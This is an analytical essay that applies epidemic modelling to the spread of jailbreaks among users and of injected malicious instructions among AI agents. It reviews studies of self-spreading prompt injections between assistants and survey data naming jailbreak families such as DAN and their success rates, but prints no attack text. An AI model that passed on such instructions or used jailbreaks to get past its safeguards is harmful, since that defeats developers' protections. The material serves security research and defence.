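Goel, Watts and colleagues introduced a measure called structural virality to distinguish broadcasts from person-to-person spread, and applied it to news, videos, pictures and petitions on Twitter. It is the average number of steps between two people in the tree of who passed the item to whom. *Networks in a World Unknown* (2020), a study of public WhatsApp groups in the Venezuelan refugee crisis, shows that a pure broadcast to a group of n people, counting the sender, has a value of 2(n − 1)/n, which stays below 2 however large the audience. A branching tree has no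 such limit, and if 1,000 people pass something along in single file, the average is about 334 steps.

*The Message or the Messenger?* (Chan, Lai and colleagues, 2017) reports that Goel's team found petitions spread from person to person more than other kinds of content did. For the very largest cascades, though, broadcasting seems to matter most, at least on the Chinese platform Weibo. *A Survey of Information Cascade Analysis* (2020) presents data in which median structural virality rises slightly with size, from 1.97 to 2.26, for posts with up to 3,000 shares. Above 3,000 it drops to 2.05, because the biggest successes depend on organisations and celebrities with many followers. *Innovation adoption* (2021) points out that structural virality ignores which person was the source, so it doesn't always distinguish cascades that began in different ways.

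Researchers cannot tell the two shapes apart from the reproduction number alone if the data cover a whole cascade. A finished cascade of 1,000 people that began with one person contains 999 transmissions, an average of 0.999 per person, whether one account reached everybody or the item passed through ten generations. Any finished cascade with a single source gives a value just below 1, so researchers have to look at the early generations or at many separate introductions to learn about the threshold.

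*Branching Dynamics of Viral Information Spreading* (2011) describes email marketing campaigns in which 7,225 people started cascades and another 2,002 passed the message on after receiving it. If everyone who passed the message on counts as a case, 9,227 cases led to 2,002 new ones, so R was about 0.22 (assuming that the people who started cascades and the later spreaders behaved alike). That is far below the threshold of 1, yet 77% of participants received the message from another participant. A message can therefore spread mostly from person to person and still depend on a constant supply of new starting points. Only 8.36% of the people who received a recommendation passed it on, so each spreader would have had to reach about twelve people for R to be 1.

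The campaign emails left a record of who had sent the message to whom, but often researchers have only a list of times. Chan and colleagues had dated signatures from the Obama White House's petition site and developed measures to infer from the timing how each petition had spread. They concluded that successful petitions were probably both more infectious and more dependent on person-to-person sharing than unsuccessful ones. They inferred this from the shape of the signature curves, and nobody could check it against the actual chains of sharing.

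Follower links don't fully solve the problem. *Empirical Evaluation of Link Deletion Methods for Limiting Information Diffusion* (2026) estimated that retweet cascades would still have been large if half of the links between users had been deleted. One possible reason is that many users come across tweets through something other than the accounts they follow. If so, a researcher who assigned each of those users to a followed account would record transmissions that never happened.

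Discussion boards record who replied to whom. *Modelling superspreading dynamics and circadian rhythms in online discussion boards* (2025) gives each opening post its own reproduction number, which sets how many replies it is expected to get, so a few posts can attract most of the discussion. Replies would be a poor count of cases for a jailbreak, because some people reply to say that it doesn't work and others copy it without replying.

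### AI agents

The most detailed transmission records so far come from a software experiment. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) reports how malicious instructions spread through simulated groups of AI assistants whose users exchanged files. Its twelve largest runs had 30 assistants each and three starting points. Assistants infected in the first 15 of up to 60 time steps went on to infect 1.3 to 2.1 others on average. R then fell below 1 as the uninfected assistants ran out.

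Transmission was very uneven. Of the 318 infected assistants, 53% infected nobody, while the top 20% caused 69% of transmissions. Some of the 53% caught the infection too late to pass it on, but even among assistants infected in the first 30 steps, 43% infected nobody and the top 20% caused 62% of transmissions. Transmission was less uneven when the underlying model was GPT-5.6 Luna. No assistant then infected more than three others, and the top 20% caused 49% of transmissions.

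Files could remain infectious long after anyone had last worked on them. The median infection came three steps after the infected file was written, but one file was still infecting new readers 41 steps after an assistant wrote it. In another run, one line of infections stalled for 23 steps and then resumed. A forum post about a jailbreak could behave in the same way, so a quiet spell would not be enough to show that the outbreak had ended.

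The values of R above 1 are partly a product of the experiment's design. Before measuring R, the researchers revised the instructions for each model until they reliably passed from one assistant to another. The experiment therefore shows that instructions with an R above 1 exist, but gives little evidence of how well a typical set would spread. The researchers also scripted who read which files, which limited the spread. Case numbers grew roughly linearly, by about one assistant every two steps, instead of doubling.

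Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorm*, published much higher figures, an R0 of 21 to 32. These are projections. In their trials, an attack by one agent on another succeeded between 40% and 84% of the time, depending on the model. Zhang and colleagues then assumed that every infected agent meets five others per cycle, which gives 2.0 to 4.2 new infections per cycle, and that operators clean up 5% of infected agents per cycle. With s for the success rate and c for the share cleaned up, their formula works out as

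R0 = ln(1 + 5s) / −ln(1 − c).

At c = 0.05 this runs from 21 to 32. The paper also considers cleaning up half of the infected agents each cycle (c = 0.5), for which the same formula gives 1.6 to 2.4. Both ranges come from the same trials and differ only in the share of infected agents that operators are assumed to clean up each cycle.

In other studies, the problem is the formula. Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues (2026), in *Behind the Prompt*, collected 370,737 posts from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and tracked mentions of software capabilities such as trading tools or exploits. They calculated R0 as 1/(1 − f), where f is the share of agents that had mentioned a capability. As the paper acknowledges, this exceeds 1 as soon as a single agent mentions the capability. The published values are 3.53 for capabilities with both harmless and harmful uses, 2.33 for benign ones and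 1.26 for risky ones, with 1.09 for prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack an agent). These figures count only agents that mentioned at least one of the tracked capabilities. If f is instead the share of all agents on the site, the values for the three groups fall to between 1.09 and 1.39.

Zerhoudi and colleagues also ran a better test, shuffling the dates of the mentions 1,000 times to see whether the real timing looked more like spreading than chance would produce. It did for the benign and dual-use groups, but not for the risky group (p = 0.993). So despite the R0 of 1.26, there is no sign in the timing that agents were picking up risky topics from one another.

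The paper also concludes that even a 70% cut in transmission would leave R0 above 1 in every group. But it states that R0 falls in proportion to transmission, so a 70% cut should lower the benign group's R0 from 2.33 to 0.70. The published results seem to come from reducing f and applying the formula again, which can never give a value below 1. For a 30% cut, this method lowers 3.53 to the reported 2.01, whereas a proportional reduction would give 2.47.

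A multiplier causes a similar problem in *AI-Gram* (Shin, 2026), which reports a mean R0 of 4.13 for visual themes in a network of 1,007 image-posting agents. Shin counted the agents that posted on a theme within 48 hours of its first appearance, then multiplied the count by three to allow for links that the data might miss. One such agent is enough to give an R0 of 3, so, as Shin notes, an R0 above 1 means little. Without the multiplier, the mean is about 1.4. Even that figure attributes every later post on the theme to the first poster, including posts by agents that may never have seen the original.

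Two papers from the second half of 2026 calculate what could happen in an outbreak but do not measure one. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) uses published success rates for prompt injection and finds that one compromised agent could start an outbreak through a channel that ten agents read. With ten readers, R exceeds 1 if more than one in ten becomes infected and passes the infection on through a similar channel.

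*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) is the only one of these papers to use a matrix with separate types, which are networked agents that can write to shared channels and more isolated agents. On average, a networked agent infects 0.75 networked and 0.40 isolated agents, and an isolated agent infects 0.55 networked and 0.45 isolated agents. Neither group could sustain an infection alone, but they infect each other enough to raise the dominant eigenvalue to 1.092. A second matrix represents security controls with smaller entries and has a dominant eigenvalue of 0.381. Matsuoka made up the entries and describes them as "not field estimates".

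In Matsuoka's matrices the rows are the sources of infection, whereas in the next-generation matrix above the columns are. Reading Matsuoka's columns as the sources leaves the eigenvalue unchanged, so the mistake is easy to miss, but it changes the settled mix. For the first matrix, it gives 54% networked agents instead of the correct 62%, and 1.30 new cases per networked agent instead of 1.15.

### From agents to people

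Experimenters can log everything an agent reads. *Share-Borne AI Virus* used such logs to identify a likely source for most infections. It chose the last infected assistant or original planted file that each newly infected assistant had read from. Where the file involved could be checked, it was infected in 23 of 24 cases. Users who copy a jailbreak from a forum leave no comparable trail, but the agent logs could still help test methods for estimating R when a jailbreak spreads among users. Somebody could hide most of a log, estimate R from the rest and compare the estimate with the true R.

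The size of R in the experiment applies less well to people, because the assistants copied instructions with little selection, while people ignore most of what they see. In the main tests, an assistant that read an infected file picked up the instructions between 69% and 100% of the time, depending on the model. Only 1.3% of Digg users voted for a story after one friend had, and 8.36% of the people who received a marketing email passed it on.

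LLM agents can be set up to choose whether to pass something on. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026), networks of 1,000 agents spread posts about migration, gun rights and defunding the police. Each agent had instructions to act like a social media user who wants engagement, and it decided whether to share a post each time more of its neighbours had done so. The agents had no memory of earlier decisions, so they decided afresh at each exposure, whereas people on Digg who had passed over a story once rarely changed their minds.

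Suppose, for illustration, that people adopted a jailbreak at a tenth of the rate at which the assistants adopted their instructions. With the same contacts, an R of 1.3 to 2.1 would fall to roughly 0.13 to 0.21, and the jailbreak would die out. But the contacts would differ, because each assistant in the large runs exchanged files with three to nine others, while a single forum post can have thousands of readers.

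## What would count as infection, transmission and recovery for a jailbreak?

To build a next-generation matrix for a jailbreak, a modeller has to decide who counts as a case, what counts as passing the jailbreak on, and when a case ends. No test can identify a case the way a laboratory test can for measles, so these definitions are the modeller's choice, and some choices change R. The jailbreak numbers below are invented for illustration.

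### Three definitions of a case

The broadest definition counts everyone who has seen the jailbreak as infected. *Rumor spreading model considering rumor credibility, correlation and crowd classification* counts anyone who has heard a rumour as infected, even if they never repeat it. This definition suits jailbreaks less well than rumours. Anyone who has heard a rumour can repeat it, but someone who scrolls past a jailbreak may never try it, and it may not work if they do.

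With one type of user, the choice between counting holders and counting viewers as infected affects the number of cases more than it affects R. Suppose each holder shows the jailbreak to 100 people and two of them become holders, so R is 2. If we count viewers instead, one in fifty becomes a holder and shows it to 100 more people, so each viewer leads to two new viewers on average. R is still 2, but there are fifty times as many cases, and 98% of them never show the jailbreak to anyone.

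The narrowest definition counts only users who have used the jailbreak for harm. Harm is why jailbreaks matter, but many of the people who pass one on may do nothing harmful with it. Suppose each holder passes the jailbreak to two new people on average, so that R is 2, and one holder in ten uses it for harm. The number of harmful users then doubles every generation, even though each one passes the jailbreak directly to an average of only 0.2 other harmful users. An analyst who counted only those direct links would wrongly expect the jailbreak to disappear. Harm is also hard to establish because it often depends on what a user does after the conversation ends.

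Counting holders, the users who have a working copy, avoids both problems. It leaves out people who merely saw the jailbreak, and it includes everyone who can use it or pass on a copy they know to work. On this definition, the terms from epidemiology translate as follows:

| In an epidemic | For a jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Susceptible person | A user with access to the model who doesn't have the jailbreak and would keep it if it worked |
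| Infection | The user gets a copy to work for the first time |
| Transmission | The user got that copy from an earlier holder, directly or through a post |
| Recovery | The copy stops working for the user, or the user gives it up |

A user can recover when the developer closes their account, when they lose interest, or when the developer patches the model. A patch can end every case on the same day.

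A jailbreak can work on one model and fail on another, so the definition of infection has to name the model. It also has to say how reliably the jailbreak must work. A user who discovers the same jailbreak independently counts as a new introduction from outside, like a traveller who arrives with an infection. Someone who forwards a link without trying the jailbreak isn't a case, but anyone who becomes a holder through that link is a case caused by the holder who originally posted it.

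Rewording is the hardest case, since people refine jailbreaks as they share them. Changing the payload (the harmful request itself) doesn't make a new jailbreak if the exploit around it stays the same. When the exploit changes, two versions could be counted as the same jailbreak if a single patch would stop both. This rule matches what the developer cares about, but it may be impossible to apply until there is a patch to test.

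### What goes into each entry of the matrix

Brouwer describes R0 as the product of duration, opportunity, transmission probability and susceptibility, a list taken from Kucharski. For a jailbreak, we can write each entry of K in nearly the same way:

new holders = people reached per day × chance they try it × chance it works and they keep it × days it stays usable.

Suppose a sharer's posts reach 40 casual users a day. One in twenty tries the jailbreak, and 40% of those who try it succeed and keep it. If the jailbreak stays usable for ten days, the sharer creates 40 × 0.05 × 0.4 × 10 = 8 casual holders.

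The other entries need their own values, because a message from a friend reaches far fewer people than a forum post does but is more likely to persuade them. These values give a complete matrix:

| Who passes it to whom | People reached per day | Chance they try it | Chance it works and they keep it | Days usable | New holders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual holder to casual users | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 10 | 0.3 |
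| Casual holder to sharers | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10 | 0.05 |
| Sharer to casual users | 40 | 0.05 | 0.4 | 10 | 8 |
| Sharer to sharers | 2 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 10 | 0.5 |

"People reached" should include only people who haven't seen the jailbreak before, since repeat exposures on Digg added almost nothing. The daily rate doesn't have to be steady. If a post gets most of its readers on the first day, we can replace the rate and the number of days with the total number of people the post reaches while the jailbreak still works.

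Multiplying averages is safe only if the factors are unrelated, and reach and duration probably are related, because a developer is likely to notice a popular jailbreak sooner. Suppose half the sharers reach 70 casual users a day but their jailbreak lasts four days, while the other half reach 10 a day and theirs lasts sixteen. The averages are 40 people a day and ten days, which multiply to 400 people per sharer. But the first half reach 280 people each and the second half 160, an average of 220. The entry is then 4.4 instead of 8, which lowers R from just above 1 to 0.88. It would therefore be better to measure each sharer's total reach than to multiply two averages.

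### A worked example with casual holders and sharers

In matrix form, the four values are:

| | Caused by one casual holder | Caused by one sharer |
|---|---|---|
| New casual holders | 0.3 | 8 |
| New sharers | 0.05 | 0.5 |

A casual holder creates 0.35 new holders in total and a sharer creates 8.5. The diagonal entries add up to 0.8 and the determinant is 0.15 − 0.4 = −0.25, so

R = ½ × (0.8 + √(0.64 + 1)) = 1.04.

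The jailbreak would spread slowly, even though neither group could sustain it alone, as in Matsuoka's example with two kinds of AI agent. Casual holders pass it to too few people, and sharers pass it mostly to casual users.

The reproduction number is the average of the two totals, weighted by each group's share of new holders. Once the mix of new holders has settled, 8.5% are sharers, because in this example sharers are more likely than casual users to pick up the jailbreak. The average is therefore 0.915 × 0.35 + 0.085 × 8.5 = 1.04. Sharers make up only 5% of interested users, and weighting by that share instead gives 0.95 × 0.35 + 0.05 × 8.5 = 0.76, which wrongly suggests that the jailbreak will die out.

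Analysts therefore need to measure the share of sharers carefully. The average crosses 1 when sharers make up 8% of new holders, so an analyst would have to distinguish 5% from 8.5% to tell which side of the threshold the average is on. In a sample of 100 holders, that is a difference of three or four sharers.

The type reproduction number for sharers, which counts the new sharers that one sharer causes directly or through chains of casual holders, is

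0.5 + (0.05 × 8)/(1 − 0.3) = 1.07.

The type reproduction number here is a little further from 1 than R is. In *Extending the type reproduction number to infectious disease control targeting contacts*, Shuai, Heesterbeek and van den Driessche (2013) proved that when control affects only part of the matrix and every type can lead to every other, the type reproduction number is higher than R if R is above 1 and lower than R if R is below 1.

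At a value of 1.07, the jailbreak would die out if one in fifteen sharers could never pick it up. To compare strategies aimed at groups of different sizes, *Individual and neighborhood based socioeconomic factors relevant for contact behaviour* multiplies the required share of a group by the group's share of the population. Sharers are 5% of users, so the developer would need to protect one user in 300. If it protected users at random, it would need to protect about one in 26. Both figures are small because R is barely above 1.

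Van den Driessche's elasticity index measures how much each entry matters, as the percentage change in R when that entry rises by 1%. Raising either the 8 or the 0.05 by 10% increases R by about 3%. The same percentage rise in the 0.5 increases R by 2.8%, and in the 0.3 by only 1.2%. If the jailbreak stayed usable 10% longer for everybody, every entry would rise by 10%, and so would R.

The 8 and the 0.05 matter equally because every chain that passes from sharers to casual holders and back uses both. Shuai and colleagues showed that in any two-type matrix, reducing R to 1 takes the same proportional cut in either of these entries. Here the cut is one eighth, so each sharer would have to create 7 casual holders instead of 8, or each casual holder 0.044 sharers instead of 0.05. The first change would be much easier to detect.

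The matrix so far assumes that a casual holder stays one, although some may later start posting jailbreaks themselves. *Rabies Vaccination Targets for Stray Dog Populations* makes a similar simplifying assumption that dogs never move between being strays and being confined, even though they can. Another solution is to define a holder's type by their situation when they first get the jailbreak, and count anything they do later in that type's column.

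Suppose one casual holder in fifty later becomes a sharer and then creates as many new holders as any other sharer. The average casual holder now creates 0.3 + 0.02 × 8 = 0.46 casual holders and 0.05 + 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.06 sharers. R rises from 1.04 to 1.17. Even this rare change raises R a lot because sharers create so many more new holders than casual holders do.

### How many people end up with the jailbreak

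R is a growth factor. The number of people who eventually get the jailbreak also depends on other things, including who had it first if R is below 1.

Suppose every entry of the matrix is half as large, for instance because the jailbreak stays usable for five days instead of ten. R is then 0.52. To find the expected number of holders, we add up all the generations. The starting cases are the first term, K times those cases gives the next generation, K² the one after, and so on. When R is below 1, the sum I + K + K² + ... equals (I − K)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix. For the halved matrix, it is:

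| | Starting from one casual holder | Starting from one sharer |
|---|---|---|
| Casual holders, in all | 1.40 | 7.44 |
| Sharers, in all | 0.05 | 1.58 |
| Total | 1.4 | 9.0 |

These totals include the person who starts the chain. A single-type model with the same R would give 1/(1 − 0.52), or about 2.1, which is wrong for both starting points.

An estimate of R based only on the period just after the first forum post would also be too high. A single sharer creates 4.25 new holders in the first generation, so the jailbreak would seem to be spreading quickly. The next three generations have only about 1.8, 1.0 and 0.5 new holders, because most of the first people to copy the jailbreak are casual holders who pass on very little.

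Expected totals rise steeply as R approaches 1:

| Size of every entry, compared with the original matrix | R | Total from one casual holder | Total from one sharer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.52 | 1.4 | 9 |
| 75% | 0.78 | 2.6 | 26 |
| 90% | 0.94 | 7.7 | 102 |

So one post can spread a jailbreak to a hundred people even if the jailbreak can't sustain its own spread. If it gets the model to help with something very dangerous, a hundred people with access to it may be far too many.

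When R is above 1, the sum grows without limit because the matrix assumes an endless supply of new people. The number of susceptible users then limits the spread. For a single type, the final-size equation from Vegvari and colleagues gives the share of susceptible users who eventually get the jailbreak. That share is 58% when R is 1.5, assuming that nobody patches the jailbreak and that people keep behaving as they did at the start.

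If 58% of the users who would want the jailbreak get it, that is about 700 people out of 1,200, or 580,000 out of a million. R doesn't include the number of users who would want a jailbreak, and nobody knows that number.

The mix of users also matters above the threshold. For R = 1.04, the single-type equation predicts that nearly 8% of susceptible users get the jailbreak. If we extend the equation to two types and use the matrix above, with sharers making up 5% of susceptible users, the figure is under 6%. The figure drops because the spread depends on sharers, and susceptible sharers run out faster than susceptible casual users (about 9% of sharers get the jailbreak, compared with 5% of casual users).

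Britain's 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic offers some evidence on how well R0 predicts an outbreak's size. In an analysis described in *The Failure of R0* (Li, Blakeley and Smith?, 2011), R0 accounted for only 29.3% of the standard deviation in the epidemic's impact. (The question mark is part of Smith?'s name.) About 20% of introductions led to epidemics at R0 = 1, and only around 50% did even at the highest plausible values. Much depended on whether the first infected farms had neighbours that could easily catch and spread the disease. The equivalent for a jailbreak would be whether the first person to post it has an audience likely to share it.

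### Websites that host prompts

Jailbreaks can also spread through websites where users post prompts for others to copy. A posted prompt can stay up long after its author has lost interest, which makes it a reservoir, a source outside the infected population that can keep infecting people. Contaminated water is a reservoir for cholera. In one cholera model that Shuai and colleagues analysed, the water has its own row and column in the matrix. Infected people release bacteria into the water, the water infects people, and the bacteria also multiply in the water.

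Suppose the average holder passes a jailbreak to 0.5 people directly and also posts 0.2 listings, each of which leads to 2 new holders. If we count only people as cases, we can fold the listings into the holder's total, and R is 0.5 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.90. If we count listings as a type of case, we need a matrix:

| | Caused by one holder | Caused by one listing |
|---|---|---|
| New holders | 0.5 | 2 |
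| New listings | 0.2 | 0 |

R is now the positive solution of λ² − 0.5λ − 0.4 = 0, which is 0.93. The jailbreak itself hasn't changed, but passing from one holder to another through a listing now counts as two generations instead of one, so the decline per generation looks slower.

The two versions of R are always on the same side of 1. At λ = 1, the left-hand side of the equation is 1 − 0.5 − 0.4, which is 1 minus the folded R. Both values of R are below 1 if this result is positive and above 1 if it is negative.

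When R0 is far from 1, the two values can differ widely. Using published estimates for a 2006 cholera outbreak in Angola, Van den Driessche adds 4.84 new cases per case through water to 1.05 through direct transmission, which gives an R0 of 5.89. If we treat the water as a type, the equation has the same form as the one for listings, and R0 is about 2.79. Putting these values into 1 − 1/R0 suggests that a perfect vaccine would have to reach 83% of people if R0 is 5.89, but 64% if it is 2.79.

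The right answer is 83%, because vaccination protects people and does not directly affect the water. The type reproduction number for people is 1.05 + 4.84 = 5.89 in both versions. Similarly, the type reproduction number for holders of our jailbreak is 0.90 whether or not listings have their own row. The type reproduction number is therefore better to report than R when the model includes websites.

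In the cholera estimates, the reproduction number for direct transmission alone was slightly above 1, so even perfectly clean water would not have ended the outbreak. Similarly, taking down listings can stop a jailbreak from spreading only if each holder directly passes it to fewer than one new holder on average.

Websites may also copy listings from one another, much as bacteria multiply in water. In our example, R reaches 1 if each listing leads to 0.2 further listings on other sites, and 1.13 if it leads to 0.5. An analyst who tracked only what users posted would miss this copying and still calculate an R of 0.90.

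According to *Season of death, pathogen persistence and wildlife behaviour*, pathogens that survive in environmental reservoirs can cause new outbreaks years later, and the agent that causes scrapie in sheep can last at least 16 years. An old listing can likewise restart the spread of a jailbreak, but only while the jailbreak still works on some model that people use. The estimate of 2 new holders per listing should therefore cover that whole period, including people who find the page later through a search.

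### How much R depends on the way the model is set up

Li and colleagues object to R0 on these grounds. In one of their examples, each infected person infects two mosquitoes and each infected mosquito infects three people. One human case therefore leads to six more human cases, but a next-generation matrix with both species as types gives an R0 of √6, or about 2.45. In another example, infection passes from people to ticks to livestock and back to people. One human case leads to 24 more, but the matrix gives an R0 of 2.88.

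Li and colleagues then applied several methods of calculating R0 to a single model of malaria. Most of the results differed, and the only property they all shared was a threshold at 1. They conclude that "the concept is meaningless" unless a researcher states the method and the assumptions and shows that the number really is a threshold.

In the mosquito example, 6 is the growth per round trip and 2.45 is the growth per step, so the example is less damaging than it appears. Confusion arises when somebody reports R0 without the matrix.

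Cushing and Diekmann (2016), in *The many guises of R0 (a didactic note)*, accept that deciding what counts as a new infection brings "an element of choice" into R0. Van den Driessche and Watmough had argued that only one such decision is epidemiologically correct, and Li and colleagues replied that the modeller must still judge what "correct" means. Li and colleagues seem to be right about jailbreaks, because there is no biology to appeal to. The modeller can choose, for convenience, whether to treat a listing as a new case or as something done by someone who already has the jailbreak.

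Groups can cause a more serious problem, because a disease may fail to invade even when its R0 is above 1. Li and colleagues cite simulations of diseases that spread within separate groups and only occasionally between them. These diseases could not invade if the average group size, multiplied by the number of times an infected individual moved between groups, was less than 1. A jailbreak that circulates in private chats could behave the same way. If every chat has twenty members who all get the jailbreak soon after one does, and each has a 3% chance of taking it to another chat, the first holder may well pass it to five or ten people. But each chat infects only 20 × 0.03 = 0.6 others on average, so the jailbreak dies out. Here it makes more sense to treat the whole chat as the case, as epidemiologists sometimes do with households.

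Li and colleagues' most artificial example also has a realistic counterpart. They add the same number to the rates at which infections begin and end. The additions cancel, so the model predicts the same epidemic, but R0 moves closer to 1.

Something similar would happen if a developer closed holders' accounts, the holders opened new ones, and an analyst counted every account as a case. Suppose each holder passes the jailbreak to two other people and uses four accounts on average, one after another. Those four accounts lead to two new users' first accounts and three replacements, so R is 5/4 = 1.25 per account, compared with 2 per person. Based on the lower figure, the developer would expect to stop the spread by preventing 20% of transmission, but it would need to prevent 50%. Developers' records are organised by account, so they would need a way to tell which accounts belong to the same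 person before they could count cases.

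## What do records of shared jailbreaks show?

No public record lists who has a given jailbreak, but researchers can see posts in which people offer jailbreaks to others, and they have logs from a few chatbots whose users agreed to have their conversations published. Most of this evidence dates from 2023 and early 2024 and concerns models that are now obsolete, so it is better evidence of how people share jailbreaks than of how well jailbreaks work today.

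### The 2023 survey

*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is the most detailed survey, and covers 15,140 prompts that people shared between December 2022 and December 2023, roughly ChatGPT's first year. The prompts came from three sections of the discussion site Reddit, six servers on the chat platform Discord, three websites for sharing prompts and two public datasets. Shen, Chen and colleagues counted 1,405 jailbreaks among them, relying mostly on users' own labels.

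To find related jailbreaks, the researchers compared every pair of texts by the number of single-character edits needed to turn one into the other. They linked pairs that were similar enough, then used a clustering algorithm to sort the linked texts into 131 groups, most of them small.

| | Groups with fewer than nine jailbreaks | Larger groups |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all groups | 91% | 9% |
| Accounts that posted them, on average | 2 | 24 |
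| Sources where they appeared, on average | 2 | 7 |
| Time from first to last post, on average | 42 days | 208 days |

Shen and colleagues plausibly suggest that people pass on and adapt the jailbreaks that work, while the others soon disappear. But the two columns would differ even if every jailbreak worked equally well, because a group of thirty texts is more likely than a group of three to include both a very early post and a very late one, and it usually involves more accounts. Some of the durations behind the 208-day figure are also cut short, because people were still posting new versions when the survey ended.

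Similar wording doesn't prove copying. Two people's jailbreaks can end up in the same group because both follow a well-known template, even if neither person saw the other's post. A copied jailbreak that has been thoroughly rewritten can end up in a different group from the original. The survey's groups also don't show whether a single patch would stop both the original and the rewrite.

Of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks, 632 (78.7%) shared only one, which Shen and colleagues take as a sign that most were amateurs. But 28 accounts kept sharing them for more than 100 days, averaging nine jailbreaks each. The busiest account, on Discord, posted 36 across three servers in 250 days and quickly adapted its jailbreaks to newer models.

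Few members posted jailbreaks, even in a forum devoted to them. The survey found jailbreaks from 183 accounts in the Reddit section r/ChatGPTJailbreak, or 1.4% of its approximately 13,500 members. The rest may have copied jailbreaks, only read about them, or joined and never come back.

Many prompts labelled as jailbreaks in the survey's dataset don't meet the definition of a universal jailbreak. Piet and colleagues reviewed 2,674 prompts with that label (more than the 1,405 the survey analysed) and accepted only 938, about a third, as universal. Many of the others were long role-play scenarios meant to produce sexual content.

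### From forums to websites

Jailbreaks usually appeared on Reddit or Discord first and reached the prompt-sharing websites an average of 23 days later. The best-known family, "Do Anything Now" (DAN), first appeared in one subreddit on 8 January 2023. Variants appeared in other subreddits and on Discord about a month later.

Until August 2023, Reddit and Discord together supplied at least 62% of each month's jailbreaks. From September, websites supplied more than 75%. Shen and colleagues explain that people had begun to offer a jailbreak packaged with a model as a service, which the forums helped to promote. Customers of such a service can use the jailbreak without seeing its text. Those who haven't seen the text can share only a link, which stops working if the website takes the service down.

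Part of this shift may come from how the prompts were labelled. When Piet and colleagues relabelled the data, they used keywords to discard 1,036 role-play prompts, all from FlowGPT, the largest source of jailbreaks among the survey's websites. Growth in role-play on that one website could therefore look like a general migration of jailbreaks.

One group of jailbreaks, labelled "Anarchy" in the survey, took 109 days to get from Discord to the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. Shen and colleagues found Discord comments explicitly asking users not to post these jailbreaks on public platforms, to avoid detection. The requests may have slowed the spread but didn't prevent it, since any one member could repost a jailbreak.

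One of the websites, JailbreakChat, let users vote for jailbreaks that worked and against those that didn't. These votes are unusually useful because an upvote is close to a report that somebody has become a holder. Piet and colleagues recovered 188 archived snapshots of the site from 2023, covering 76 universal jailbreaks, and found that different ones dominated at different times. But they wanted data for testing jailbreak detectors, so they treated the day a jailbreak received the most net votes as its first day and ignored the earlier votes. Anyone studying how a jailbreak became popular would have to go back to the snapshots.

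### People who used copied jailbreaks

Posts show who offers a jailbreak but not who uses it. The best public evidence on use comes from Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *WildChat*, who offered free access to OpenAI's models to anyone willing to have their conversations published. Between April 2023 and May 2024 they collected about a million conversations from 204,736 IP addresses. Many of the jailbreaks people typed in were exact copies of texts circulating online, so copying certainly happened. These are the seven most prominent ones, with each IP address counted as a user:

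| Jailbreak | Uses | Users | Uses per user | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narotica | 3,903 | 211 | 18.5 | 62% |
| Do Anything Now | 2,337 | 531 | 4.4 | 16% |
| NsfwGPT | 1,684 | 294 | 5.7 | 68% |
| EroticaChan | 883 | 88 | 10.0 | 66% |
| 4chan user | 408 | 56 | 7.3 | 61% |
| Alphabreak | 356 | 72 | 4.9 | 38% |
| JailMommy | 274 | 45 | 6.1 | 71% |

Do Anything Now had by far the most users and the lowest success rate. One explanation is that it was famous enough for people to keep trying it after OpenAI had largely blocked it. Another is that its users asked for milder things, which would lower its measured success rate because Zhao and colleagues counted a success when an automated filter flagged the model's reply as toxic. A jailbreak written for erotica will set off that filter more often than one people try out of curiosity.

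If we accept that measure, Do Anything Now worked about 370 times, so at most 370 of its 531 users got it to work. The others had a copy but were not holders as defined here. Counting everyone who tries a jailbreak would therefore overstate the number of cases, probably by the most for the most famous jailbreaks.

Far more people used these jailbreaks than posted them. The survey's main Do Anything Now group came from 39 accounts, compared with 531 users on this one small service. For Alphabreak, the related group came from 22 accounts, compared with 72 users. The ratios are rough because the two sources cover different periods and group the texts differently, but they suggest that counting only posts would miss most of the people involved.

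An IP address is a poor stand-in for a person. Zhao and colleagues noticed addresses changing mid-conversation, which would make one person look like several. People who share a network can also appear as a single user. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) analysed a later, larger version of the same data and dropped addresses linked to more than three countries, states or languages, but still advised caution about any result for individual users.

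The seven jailbreaks had at most 1,297 users between them, or 0.6% of all addresses. If the same share applied to ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, more than 7 million people would be trying jailbreaks, which is probably a large overestimate. Zhao and colleagues didn't require an account, and *JailbreakHunter* (2024) points out that anonymity tends to make jailbreak attempts more common on public research services than on commercial ones. But the 0.6% leaves out everyone who used only less prominent jailbreaks.

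A larger study, *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025), pooled 2.2 million public conversations and classed 110,229 of them, about 5%, as jailbreak attempts, a third of them successful. It counted a conversation as an attempt if software rated the user's side as toxic, and as a success if the model's side was toxic too. Someone who swears at a chatbot and gets sworn at in return would therefore count as a successful jailbreaker, while a polite request for something dangerous might not count at all. The 5% is also a share of conversations rather than users, so a few persistent users could account for many of the attempts.

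Creo and colleagues' main finding was that the jailbreak attempts were hardly more complex than ordinary conversations, as measured by length, vocabulary and several other properties of the text. They take this as a sign that there is a limit to what ordinary users can invent, and they worry that researchers could publish something more sophisticated for laypeople to replicate. Using a jailbreak takes less skill than inventing one, so a limit on invention wouldn't necessarily limit spread by copying.

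### Newer evidence

Little has replaced the 2023 survey. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (October 2026) still relies on it to describe jailbreak communities.

The most recent systematic collection seems to be the one in *PrompTrend* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025). From January to May 2025, the researchers monitored Reddit, Discord, GitHub (a site for sharing code), Twitter/X and security forums. After merging near-duplicates, they had 198 prompts, of which 43% came from Discord, 31% from Reddit, 18% from GitHub and 8% from the forums. They didn't include prompt-sharing websites such as FlowGPT, so we can't tell from these shares whether the move to websites continued.

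The study also provides little evidence about spread. Gasmi and colleagues designed their system to follow prompts over time and retest them after 7, 30, 90 and 180 days, but so far they have published only a single snapshot. Merging near-duplicates, which makes sense for testing models, also removes the copies that a study of spread would need to count.

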